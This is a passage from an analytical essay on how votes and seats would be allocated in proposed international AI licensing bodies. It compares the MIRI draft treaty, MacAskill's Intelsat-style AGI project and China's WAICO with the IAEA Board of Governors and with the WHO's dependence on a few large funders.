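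A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, examine training runs and keep the technical rules up to date. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy, adopt a budget paid for by its members, and appoint the Technical Body's Director-General, whom it could also recall. The Council would act only by consensus, and any single member could also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

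| Decision under the draft treaty | Who must agree | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run that needs approval | US and Chinese inspectors | Either inspector |
| Pause a run already under way | Technical Body | Either Council member |
| Change a compute threshold | Technical Body | Either Council member |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Both Council members | Either Council member |
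| Amend the treaty | Both Council members | Either Council member |

To start a training run, a developer must give the Technical Body its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not restrict their reasons.

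A leading state would find it hard to license a dangerous project by one of its own companies, because its main rival also has to sign. This protection weakens once training has begun. The Technical Body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, but a Council member can veto it. Read literally, the draft would let the United States keep an American company's training run going against the Technical Body's judgement, and China could do the same for a Chinese company. Either could also block a short-notice inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to watch each other through their intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it learns. Other countries would have no veto and no right to the full information.

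An applicant from a third country would be the most exposed to unjustified refusals. If a Chinese inspector refuses an American training run without good reason, an American inspector can refuse a Chinese one in return, and both governments know it. A French or Indian developer has no inspector to retaliate on its behalf. Its government could complain to the Executive Council, but the state whose inspector refused the run has a veto there.

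Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a strength, because neither state can relax the limits alone under short-term pressure. But consensus also keeps outdated limits in place, as it does in the Wassenaar Arrangement. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what once took about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The draft would slow this progress by banning research into better algorithms. The Director-General could also change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

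The draft has no separate procedure for admitting a third member to the Council. A change in the governance structure counts as an amendment, so both existing members would have to agree to it. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. They would also attend a review conference every three years, which could assess the treaty but not change it. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China. A new member would also have less power than the existing two, because the article on training runs specifies American and Chinese inspectors rather than inspectors from all Council members. Unless the Council amended that article too, the new member could veto a change of policy but would have no say over individual runs.

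Scher and colleagues favour the two leading states because no agreement could work without them, and because a treaty is easier to adapt when few parties must consent. They expect other states with leverage over AI development may join the Council, and leave its final membership to negotiation.

### A majority for the United States

The philosopher William MacAskill sketched an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it gives exact shares, which few proposals do.

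A group of governments would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Investors would own equity in the project, and governments would have votes in proportion to theirs:

- The United States would hold 52 percent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. They are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- Countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own, would share 10 percent, half of it equally and half by population.
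- Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Governments, companies and individuals could all buy, but companies and individuals would not get votes.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. These appear to include licensing decisions. Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and MacAskill does not list this approval, or a change to the threshold, among the major decisions. The United States could therefore grant or refuse every application by itself. It would also have a commercial reason to refuse, because it would own more than half of a project that might compete with the applicant.

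The main text of the note requires major decisions to have two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and setting the principles it must follow. The United States can block them alone, because everyone else together has at most 48 percent of the votes. Any four of the other founders can also block them, because only five founders would be left. Countries outside the founding group could not block a decision on their own even if their governments bought all the equity on sale, because they would have 33 percent of the votes and the nine founders' 67 percent would be just enough to pass it.

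The position of the United States also depends on the total number of votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 points of equity would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of them, slightly more than two thirds (51.3). The total would also be 77 at the start, before the project had sold any of these shares.

| Who buys the 23 points | Total votes | US share | Votes the US needs from others for two thirds |
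|---|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Governments buy half | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Governments buy 1 point | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| Governments buy none | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Governments buy none, and countries in good standing cannot vote | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The last row is there because the note is unclear about countries in good standing. The note gives them equity but lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of full membership.

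Whether the United States could take major decisions alone depends on which part of the note a treaty followed. Under the main text, it would need the support of five other founders. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for founders' support and requires only two thirds of the "vote share". If that means two thirds of the votes held by governments, the United States could choose the developer, deploy a model and amend the treaty alone. It could also declare that a country was no longer in good standing, which would cost that country its equity and its access to AI-related trade. If it means two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, the United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points. MacAskill wanted "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions, so the difference is probably a drafting error.

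MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the other founding countries, the leaders of every founding state could shut down its data centres, and decrypting a model's weights would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would restrain an American government that tried to seize the project, but would not help a German company whose application the project had refused.

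He favors an American majority because he thinks the United States would probably reject anything less. It already dominates AI, and he thinks it would otherwise most likely develop AGI without partners. A majority holder can also decide quickly. He would encourage China to join but doubts that Washington would accept it as a founder. He concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

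### How the original Intelsat shared power

Intelsat limited its American majority in a way that MacAskill's treaty text does not. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. Members invested in the system and received votes based on their expected use of it, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which favoured the United States because it included Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent.

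For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European government had to agree. On some of these matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so European governments could delay a decision but not block it if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

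This rule avoids the weakness in MacAskill's arithmetic because the United States would still have needed 12.5 percent from other members, however large its own share became. His treaty could adopt the same protection by requiring every major decision to have the support of other governments that hold a stated share of the votes.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. They also moved management of the system from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979. A 40 percent cap prevents a member from holding a majority, but on its own it still lets that member block decisions that need two thirds. The permanent agreements also created a procedure for setting up separate regional satellite systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out. This was the closest Intelsat came to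 licensing competitors.

The United States had agreed in advance to renegotiate. It expected its technical lead to shrink and cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite, so it gave up later influence in exchange for a fast agreement and initial control. MacAskill copies this arrangement by making his treaty temporary, with permanent terms to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI is growing. After five years in control of AGI, it might have little reason to give up its majority, and its partners might have little left to offer in return.

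### Equal votes in WAICO

WAICO gives every member an equal vote, judging by a commentary on its founding agreement by a professor of international law (Magliveras, 2026). A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a decision needs the support of two thirds of the members present and voting.

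At the quorum of 20, any 14 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision by the required two-thirds majority if every member present voted. Magliveras calculates that 13 could do so, but this would require at least one member to attend and abstain, assuming, as is usual, that an abstention is not a vote. He also warns that the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so one member could decide for all three. This would also require an abstention, because if two members voted, both would have to agree.

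More states have joined since. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 members, most of them in Asia and Africa, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, reports that China ratified in November and that its foreign ministry counts 38 members. If all 38 ratified and attended, China would have one of 38 votes, with 26 needed to pass a decision and 13 enough to block it.

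The case for equal votes is that AI also affects countries without an AI industry. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study written before the signing, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. Only WAICO combined membership open to every state, no test of political values and a focus on development. The Western-led bodies were mostly regional arrangements or clubs of states with shared values, and they concentrated on rights and safety.

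WAICO's members have equal votes but not equal influence. China proposed the organization, hosts it and is far ahead of the other members in AI. SESEC notes that most of the others have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. Under a two-thirds rule they could easily reject a Chinese draft, but few of them have the engineers to write an alternative. Paying higher dues does not give a member more votes. Dues follow the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, which have been based on the UN's scale of contributions since 2022, according to *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025), a paper from the Asian-Pacific Postal Union.

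If WAICO ever issued licences, most of the governments voting would have no frontier developer of their own to protect, so they would be less likely to exclude a late entrant for commercial reasons. They might still be lenient with Chinese companies, because many of them may depend on those companies for technology. WAICO also could not bind American companies while the United States was not a member.

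### The states without a vote

At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua. His objection applies to both the MIRI draft and MacAskill's plan, and it is harder to answer for them than for the IMF, because both would affect countries that had never joined. Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, and member states could sabotage or attack data centres in a country that seemed to be building superintelligence. MacAskill's project would bar countries not in good standing from AI-related trade.

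The main defence of these proposals is that the alternatives are worse. Scher and colleagues fear a race to superintelligence that could end in human extinction, and MacAskill fears that a single country would make all the decisions. A body that the leading states refused to join would prevent neither outcome. This is a good reason to give those states a strong vote on limits that their own companies must obey, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether an Indian company that meets the same limits may train a model.

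Governments that expect to lead have also tried to settle the voting rule before others could take part. According to Forethought, the United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the Intelsat talks partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, suggests that developing countries refused weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, and that the United States stayed out as a result. The Authority's Council instead divides its members into groups with different interests. Major decisions need two thirds of the Council and a majority within each group, so a large coalition cannot simply outvote a small one.

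### Voting on rules or on applicants

MacAskill's main text already contains a double majority, but its second count covers only the nine founders. If the project counted all its member states instead, and did so for ordinary decisions too, the United States could no longer decide alone whether to allow a training run, because it would need a majority of the members as well as its own 52 percent of the votes. It would keep its veto, since the other members could not form a majority of the votes without it. Capping its share at Intelsat's 40 percent would end that veto for decisions that need a simple majority, because the other members would hold at least 60 percent.

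Under a double majority, the choice of weights matters as much as the second count. The Council of the European Union normally requires the support of 55 percent of its member states, representing 65 percent of the population. On a world scale, population weights would give the United States about 4 percent of the weighted vote and make India and China the largest voters. The United States would be unlikely to agree to that. Whether a double majority favours small states or restrains large ones therefore depends on what the weights measure.

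A double majority is better suited to general rules than to individual applications. If an Indian company's application needed a majority of both the weighted votes and the states, Washington could block it in the weighted vote, or a group of competing countries could block it in the count of states. Neither would have to show that the model was dangerous. The two signatures in the MIRI draft create the same problem in a simpler form.

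Governments could instead vote only on the criteria and leave staff to apply them. A government that wanted to exclude a foreign competitor would then have to propose a rule that its own companies could pass, and defend it to the other members. The MIRI draft partly does this with its list of approved training techniques, which applies to every developer above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. But inspectors have unlimited discretion, so they can still reject a developer that keeps to the list. The drafters could require inspectors to approve any run that uses only listed techniques and stays below the ceiling, provided the developer discloses its code and data. An inspector who refused would have to name the condition the developer had failed to meet.

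Criteria can also be written to favour particular companies without naming them, as the Texas truck limits favoured the railways. When only five to ten companies are likely to apply, every government can work out in advance which ones would pass. Criteria may also miss a danger that appears only after training, which is a reason to leave inspectors some discretion. A licensing body could address both concerns by letting its staff suspend a run that met every written condition, but only for a fixed period and with published reasons. The thirty-day limit on the Director-General's emergency changes is a possible model for the fixed period.

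The two safeguards work best together. Members would adopt and change the criteria by double majority, while a staff decision on an individual application would stand unless a double majority overturned it. Under MacAskill's voting shares, the United States could not by itself reject a qualified applicant or approve an unqualified one.

A state with a veto could still block changes to the criteria, so outdated thresholds would remain a problem. One remedy is to lower the thresholds on a fixed schedule unless members vote to stop the reduction. They could fall by a factor of three each year, for example, to match the estimated progress in algorithms. A state that wanted looser rules would then have to win a vote, whereas under the MIRI draft it only has to cast a veto. These arrangements would give more power to the staff and to whoever appoints them. In the MIRI draft, the United States and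 China choose the Director-General, and either can block a candidate.

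## Reserved seats for the most advanced states: the IAEA Board of Governors

The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) appoints the Director General, subject to the approval of the General Conference, in which all of the roughly 180 member states sit. The Board also rules on whether states have kept their safeguards agreements, which let inspectors check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Each governor has one vote, so no state has the weight there that the United States has at the IMF. The leading nuclear states benefit instead from the rule for choosing Board members. Every year the outgoing Board reserves thirteen seats, most of them for the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Much the same states qualify each time, so they rarely lose their seats.

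### How Article VI fills the Board

Article VI of the Statute, the founding treaty of the IAEA, fills the Board in four steps:

1. At least sixty days before the annual General Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials such as uranium.
2. The Board compares these ten with a list of eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member there.
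3. The General Conference elects twenty members by area. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the two remaining Asian and Pacific areas one each. North America has none.
4. The General Conference elects two more members to "floating" seats, for which states from several areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific can compete.

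Designated members serve for one year, and the Board may choose them again without limit. Elected members serve for two years, and a state that has held one of the twenty area seats cannot be re-elected to one for the next term. But a state can stay on the Board without a break by moving between the two kinds of seat. Belgium had a designated seat in 2024–25 and, according to an IAEA election notice (2025), won an elected one that September. About 167 states without designated seats share eleven vacancies a year, an average of one two-year term per state every fifteen years.

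The thirteen designated seats consist of ten for the most advanced states and one for each area that the ten leave out. The Statute does not fix the total, which depends on how the Board ranks its members. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, without ranking them or giving reasons. Brazil, South Africa and Australia are each the only designated member from their area, so they probably hold the regional seats, which would put India among the top ten. If the Board had ranked India below the top ten, another state would have taken its place there, India would still have had a seat as the most advanced state in its area, and there would have been fourteen designated members.

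Most decisions need a majority of the members present and voting, so the 13 designated states cannot win such a vote against the other 22. They could still obstruct the Board if they acted together. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so twelve members can block it if everyone votes. Twelve can also stop a meeting by staying away, because the quorum is 24.

### The bargain of 1956

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the history of these rules from the Agency's archives. The United States circulated a draft statute in 1955 with sixteen seats, ten of them designated. Burma warned of a "monopoly", and Egypt thought that states claiming to be superior in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, replied that producers had a right to seats because there would be no Agency without them. India's delegate warned that a few industrial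 countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

Twelve states, including India, negotiated the final draft in Washington in 1956, and all twelve benefited from it. Eleven received designated seats on the first Board, and the Statute named the twelfth, Belgium, as one of four uranium producers that would share two further seats. India had proposed dividing the world into eight areas, which gave it a seat as the most advanced state in South Asia. At the wider conference that followed, the twelve were reluctant to reopen what they called a "delicate balance". The Philippines proposed giving the producers' seats to elected members but did not push for a vote, to avoid delaying the Agency.

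A Preparatory Commission designated the first ten states in 1957, because there was no outgoing Board to do it. It chose them as the most advanced either in the world or in their area. All ten were on the 2024 list, although not all had held their designated seats continuously. In 1963, for example, Argentina held the designated seat for Latin America and Brazil held an elected one.

### From a majority to a third

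The designated states originally had a majority on the Board. The figures below come from Mayhew, and the shares follow from them.

| Board | Designated | Elected | Total | Designated share | Members of the Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% | 60 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% | 75 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% | 103 |
| Since 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% | about 180 in 2025 |
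| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 42% | |

The first enlargement responded to complaints from Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. Some governments believed that the Washington negotiators had informally promised the area a second elected seat. In 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt but not Morocco. In 1961 it voted to add two elected seats so that the area would have three, but at the same session it declined to elect the African candidate. The Board then let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some governors called "second-class membership". The amendment took effect in 1963. In this case the full membership kept African states out, so replacing designation with election would not by itself protect weaker members.

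The second enlargement followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. These states wanted more say in a body that would now inspect them. In the 1969 talks, the United States acknowledged that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". Pakistan argued that if there had to be permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The General Conference adopted a Western-backed text in 1970 by 54 votes to nine. The text, which came into force in 1973, abolished the producers' seats, made Africa a separate area and added ten elected seats, which ended the designated members' majority.

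China's seat took far less effort. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to raise the number of most advanced states from nine to ten. China took its seat that year, although the amendment did not come into force until the end of 1989. By then, African and Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years without result. The IAEA has been much quicker to accommodate a new power than the IMF, which still gives China less than half the quota share that its own formula implies. But no state had to give up a seat for China, and a state without advanced technology could not have claimed a seat on the same basis.

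### Why nobody measures "most advanced"

Governments have proposed several measures of nuclear advancement, usually ones that favoured them. Belgium, which had argued for uranium producers in 1956, favoured counting installed nuclear power and fuel-cycle facilities in 1969. In 1977 the United States wanted to consider technical advancement and financial support for the Agency as well as geography. Niger answered that it would be absurd to leave the regions with the main uranium producers unheard. Bangladesh remarked that the United States had defined fair geographical distribution in terms of technical knowledge.

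Spain proposed the most precise rule in 1982. Designated seats would go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, based on figures the Agency had verified, and the Board would grow with the membership. In later debates, Chile objected that Latin America's share would fall, the Soviet Union saw no reason for such a radical change, and most developing countries preferred their own plan for more elected seats.

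A working group in 1988 examined six ways of apportioning seats:

- the number of states in each area;
- population;
- the development of nuclear power;
- nuclear research capability;
- the production of source materials;
- assessed contributions to the budget.

It concluded that no single factor could be the "touchstone" for an ideal Board. An expert group tried again from 1995 to 1997 with a combination of indicators. By the Board chairman's account, the criteria had "a fair measure of support", but the experts could not agree on how much weight to give each. The chairman suggested adopting the indicators as non-binding guidelines within a larger package on the Board's membership, but the package failed. According to Mayhew, nobody has attempted a comparable exercise since.

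The weights were hard to agree on because they decide who gets a seat. A government can accept that research and power generation both matter and still reject any formula that ranks it eleventh. Without a formula, the outgoing Board does not have to justify its choices. South Korea has one of the world's largest nuclear power industries but was only an elected member in 2024–25, while Belgium, with a much smaller one, was designated. There may be good reasons, but none appear in the Board's list.

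Good conduct is not a criterion for designation either. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate another member state's sovereignty. The EU still accepted that Article VI provided a basis for the decision to designate the most advanced states.

### An amendment that needs more support every year

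In 1999 the General Conference approved an enlargement to 43 seats. It would add five designated seats but only three elected ones, so the designated share would rise from 37 to 42 percent. Belgium had told the Board in 1985 that no reform could succeed unless it preserved a "blocking third". The 1999 text meets that condition, because the 18 designated members would hold more than a third of the seats.

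The amendment takes effect only if two thirds of the Agency's members formally accept it. The IAEA (2025) counted 68 acceptances in June 2025, when the amendment needed 120. The number required depends on current membership, so each new member can raise it. It was 96 in 2007 and has since risen by an average of 1.3 a year, while acceptances have grown by only one a year since 2017. If these trends continue, the amendment will never take effect.

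The second condition is that the Board adopt a list assigning every member state to one of the eight areas and that the General Conference confirm it, each by 90 percent of those present and voting. Four governors could therefore defeat the list if all 35 voted. Any later change would also require consensus within the areas affected. Arab states had sought this kind of protection because they did not want Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia area before a regional peace. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that the mere existence of one would be too politically sensitive, and others said that there were several.

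The designated states are only partly responsible for this deadlock. The United States, Canada and others resisted enlargement in the 1970s and 1980s, and most of the states that drafted or defended the old balance had seats to protect. But Brazil and Belgium, both designated in 2024, have accepted the 1999 amendment, while most of the states that would gain an area under it have not. For many governments, a small chance of a seat may not justify the work of ratifying it.

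### States that belong to no area

A member outside every area group cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan listed seventeen such "arealess" states in 2023, and VCDNP's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a summary of Mayhew's study, puts the number at twelve in September 2026. The IAEA's staff do not assign states to groups, and no group has to accept an applicant. Existing members have a reason to refuse, since each new member makes the others wait longer for the same elected seats.

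Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent more than thirty years trying to join one of the IAEA's regional groups. In 2025 it announced that it would run for the Far East seat on the Board against the Philippines, whose turn it was. Delegates then negotiated a deal on the floor of the General Conference under which Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless a member objected by November. Kazakhstan joined the group, and the Philippines kept its turn on the Board.

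A committee of sympathetic governments has suggested two ways to help the remaining states that have no area. One paper proposed assigning each of them to an area, with Israel joining Western Europe. Another would have required any group that ignored an application to give up one nomination, so that a state without an area could take the seat. Neither proposal has won much support. In 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to two to encourage the groups to be flexible, but it cannot order them to admit any state.

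### The votes on Iran

If the designated states had captured the Board, its most contested decisions should depend on their votes. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost two decades. Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the votes by country, so the designated states' votes can be separated from those of the other members.

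| | For | Against | Abstained | Without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated members | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Elected members | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Whole Board | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

The elected members alone would have passed the resolution by eleven votes to one. Even if every abstaining state had voted against it, it would have passed by 19 to 14 on the whole Board and by eleven to nine among the elected members. The designated states also disagreed with each other. Russia and China voted no, and Brazil, India and South Africa abstained.

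The June 2025 result was typical. The Board censured Iran by 20 votes to two in June 2024 (The Iran Primer, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, 2024). It passed resolutions on Iran by 19 to three in November 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*) and by 21 to three in June 2026 (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions and one member unable to vote because it was behind on its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

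These tallies are good evidence that the reserved seats did not decide the outcome, but they don't rule out influence before the vote. Abstentions make a small, united group more powerful. In June 2025 the eight designated states in favour outnumbered the three opponents, so they would have won even if all their elected supporters had abstained. The four states behind these resolutions also return to the Board every year, while most elected members leave after two. Permanent members can follow a long investigation, draft the text and choose when to present it, and some of them lend the Agency experts and pay much of its budget. It is harder to tell how much this matters, because voting records don't include resolutions that nobody proposed.

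A designated seat is weaker than a veto because its holder can be outvoted. Russia and China could not stop the Board from reporting Iran to the Security Council, but they can veto action there, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes such action as unlikely for that reason. The most powerful nuclear states may have tolerated equal votes on the Board partly because the power to impose sanctions lies with the Security Council, where five of them have vetoes.

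### "Quasi-permanent membership"

Since 2015 Iran has complained at the General Conference about the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. It argues that the Board has subordinated the more representative General Conference. Britain has replied that the Board is the Agency's "highest policy-making body", and the United States has defended the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board's composition.

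Iran has an obvious interest in weakening a Board that keeps ruling against it, and the votes give little support to the idea that a few permanent members impose those rulings. But its complaint describes the membership accurately. Ten states have held designated seats for most of the time since 1957, and sitting members choose their own successors under a criterion that no outsider can check. The American reply is weak on this point because the procedure it recommends has not changed the Board in 27 years and would increase the share of designated seats if it did.

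There is also a good argument for reserved seats, because a nuclear inspectorate needs the knowledge and cooperation of the most advanced states. India, which had warned of colonialism in 1956, agreed in 1969 that geography had to be combined with the direct and continuous participation of these states. The argument justifies seats for the United States, Russia and China. It is less convincing for the last few places, where several states have similar claims and the Board decides between them in private.

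### Reserved seats on an AI board

An AI licensing body could copy the IAEA's formula and reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI. Its founders would have to decide how to measure "most advanced", and each plausible measure favours different states.

| Measure | States likely to qualify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power on a state's territory | United States, China, and hosts of large foreign data centres | The host may not control the chips |
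| Ability of its companies' best models | United States and China | Companies may keep their best models secret, and rankings change within months |
| Production of chips and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, United States | Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would oppose its admission |

All three measures also give states an incentive to build more of what the body is supposed to restrict, since doing so could win or keep them a seat. Founders could reduce this incentive by counting only computing power that inspectors have verified, so that a secret data centre would not count towards a seat.

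The IAEA's experience suggests that founders should write the indicators and their weights into the treaty. By 1995 every government could work out how a proposed formula would affect its own seat. The United States and China could do the same for AI today, but the states competing for the lower places would find it harder, because their positions could change a great deal in ten years. The formula would also have to be binding, since governments negotiate around the IMF's formula even though it is public and precise.

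Someone other than the sitting board should apply the formula. An independent statistical office could publish the data and the resulting list, and the full membership could then confirm the list. But if members could reject individual states for any reason, a majority might exclude a qualified rival, as the General Conference once passed over African candidates. Members should therefore be able to send the list back only for an error in the data or calculation.

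Fixed terms are more difficult, because the United States and China might leave a body that regulated their companies while they had no seat on its board. For the other reserved seats, a term of three or four years, after which states are ranked again, would give late entrants a regular chance to qualify. Term limits work only if other states can compete for the seats, as the IAEA's original Statute shows. It barred the four named uranium producers from holding their two seats in consecutive years, but no other producer could qualify, so the four could alternate in pairs.

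The number of reserved seats also affects whether their holders can block decisions. On a board of 35 with the IAEA's voting rules, twelve designated members could block a two-thirds decision by themselves or break the quorum. Eleven could not break the quorum, nor could they block such a decision by themselves if everyone voted. A new body could start with far fewer designated members, since only a handful of states host frontier developers or make the chips they need.

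Members should also be able to correct the composition later. An amendment rule could fix the number of acceptances required on the day members adopt the text, so that new members would not raise it. That alone would not have brought the IAEA's amendment into force, since it has 68 acceptances, fewer than even the 96 it needed in 2007. A stronger rule would bring an approved change into force after, say, three years unless a third of the members objected, so governments could no longer hold it up merely by neglecting to ratify. The treaty should assign each state to an electoral group when it joins, without giving the group a veto, so that no member has to wait thirty years for its neighbours to let it stand for election.

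## Dependence on a few large funders

Even when every member of an organisation has one vote, a few members usually supply most of its money. *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*, by the Global Governance Forum, describes UN members as equal in decision-making but notes their "extreme inequality in financial leverage". An assessed contribution is a membership fee that every member owes, set by a common scale. A voluntary contribution is a gift, which is earmarked if the donor restricts it to a stated purpose.

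Suppose a licensing body spends $100 million a year. It collects $60 million in dues, which it uses to pay its permanent staff. The other $40 million is earmarked for particular research projects. The largest payer owes 22 percent of the dues and gives half of the earmarked money.

| | With the largest payer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | $60.0 million | $46.8 million |
| Earmarked money | $40.0 million | $20.0 million |
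| Total income | $100.0 million | $66.8 million |
| Cost of permanent staff | $55.0 million | $55.0 million |
| Dues left after salaries | $5.0 million | −$8.2 million |

Without its largest payer, the body still has more than enough money to cover every salary, but it can't spend the earmarked part on inspectors. It therefore has to find $8.2 million or dismiss about 15 percent of its staff.

The largest payer can also exploit this dependence while remaining a member. If it pays late, the other members' dues will cover salaries for about ten months. Penalties for late payment are slow, since a UN member loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes two full years of dues. A government can withhold money to win a dispute, as the United States threatened to do before members of the chemical weapons organisation removed its director in 2002.

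Earmarking works more quietly. The members may vote for a balanced programme, but donors decide which parts of it have money.

Staff may also adjust their work to avoid displeasing a donor who has asked for nothing. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) built a formal model of an organisation whose staff recommend projects to its members, including a powerful state with its own political interests. The staff "shade" their recommendations towards that state, even though their aims differ from the state's. They shade less when they have more expertise, but then the powerful state gains less from a large vote share. In the model, states take part only if the staff's expertise stays within limits. In a licensing body, an official who expected that refusing a licence would anger the largest funder might ask for one more test instead, and outsiders would find no evidence of pressure because the funder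 had applied none.

### The World Health Organization without the United States

The United States, the largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), left in January 2026, a year after announcing its withdrawal. WHO was already short of money it could spend freely. Dues made up only 16 percent of its approved budget in 2020–21, according to WHO (2025). In 2022–23, its largest contributors, counting dues and gifts, were the United States (about $1.3 billion), Germany ($860 million) and the Gates Foundation ($830 million). In 2024–25, ten contributors supplied 60 percent of the money for the base budget, which excludes polio eradication and emergency appeals, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025).

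WHO's members had recognised the problem before the United States left. They agreed to raise dues gradually to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest (WHO 2022). They approved a 20 percent increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27.

Because of the American announcement, WHO lowered its forecast of dues for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million and lost $259 million in unspent voluntary contributions. In March 2025, the base budget was still 96 percent funded, including expected gifts. Yet WHO forecast a $317 million shortfall in funding for salaries, mainly because donors had restricted most of the available money to particular purposes.

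WHO then cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 staff had left by 13 March 2026. WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-year. Even the smaller budget was $420 million short. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that the deepest cuts were at headquarters, although WHO had promised to protect its core work.

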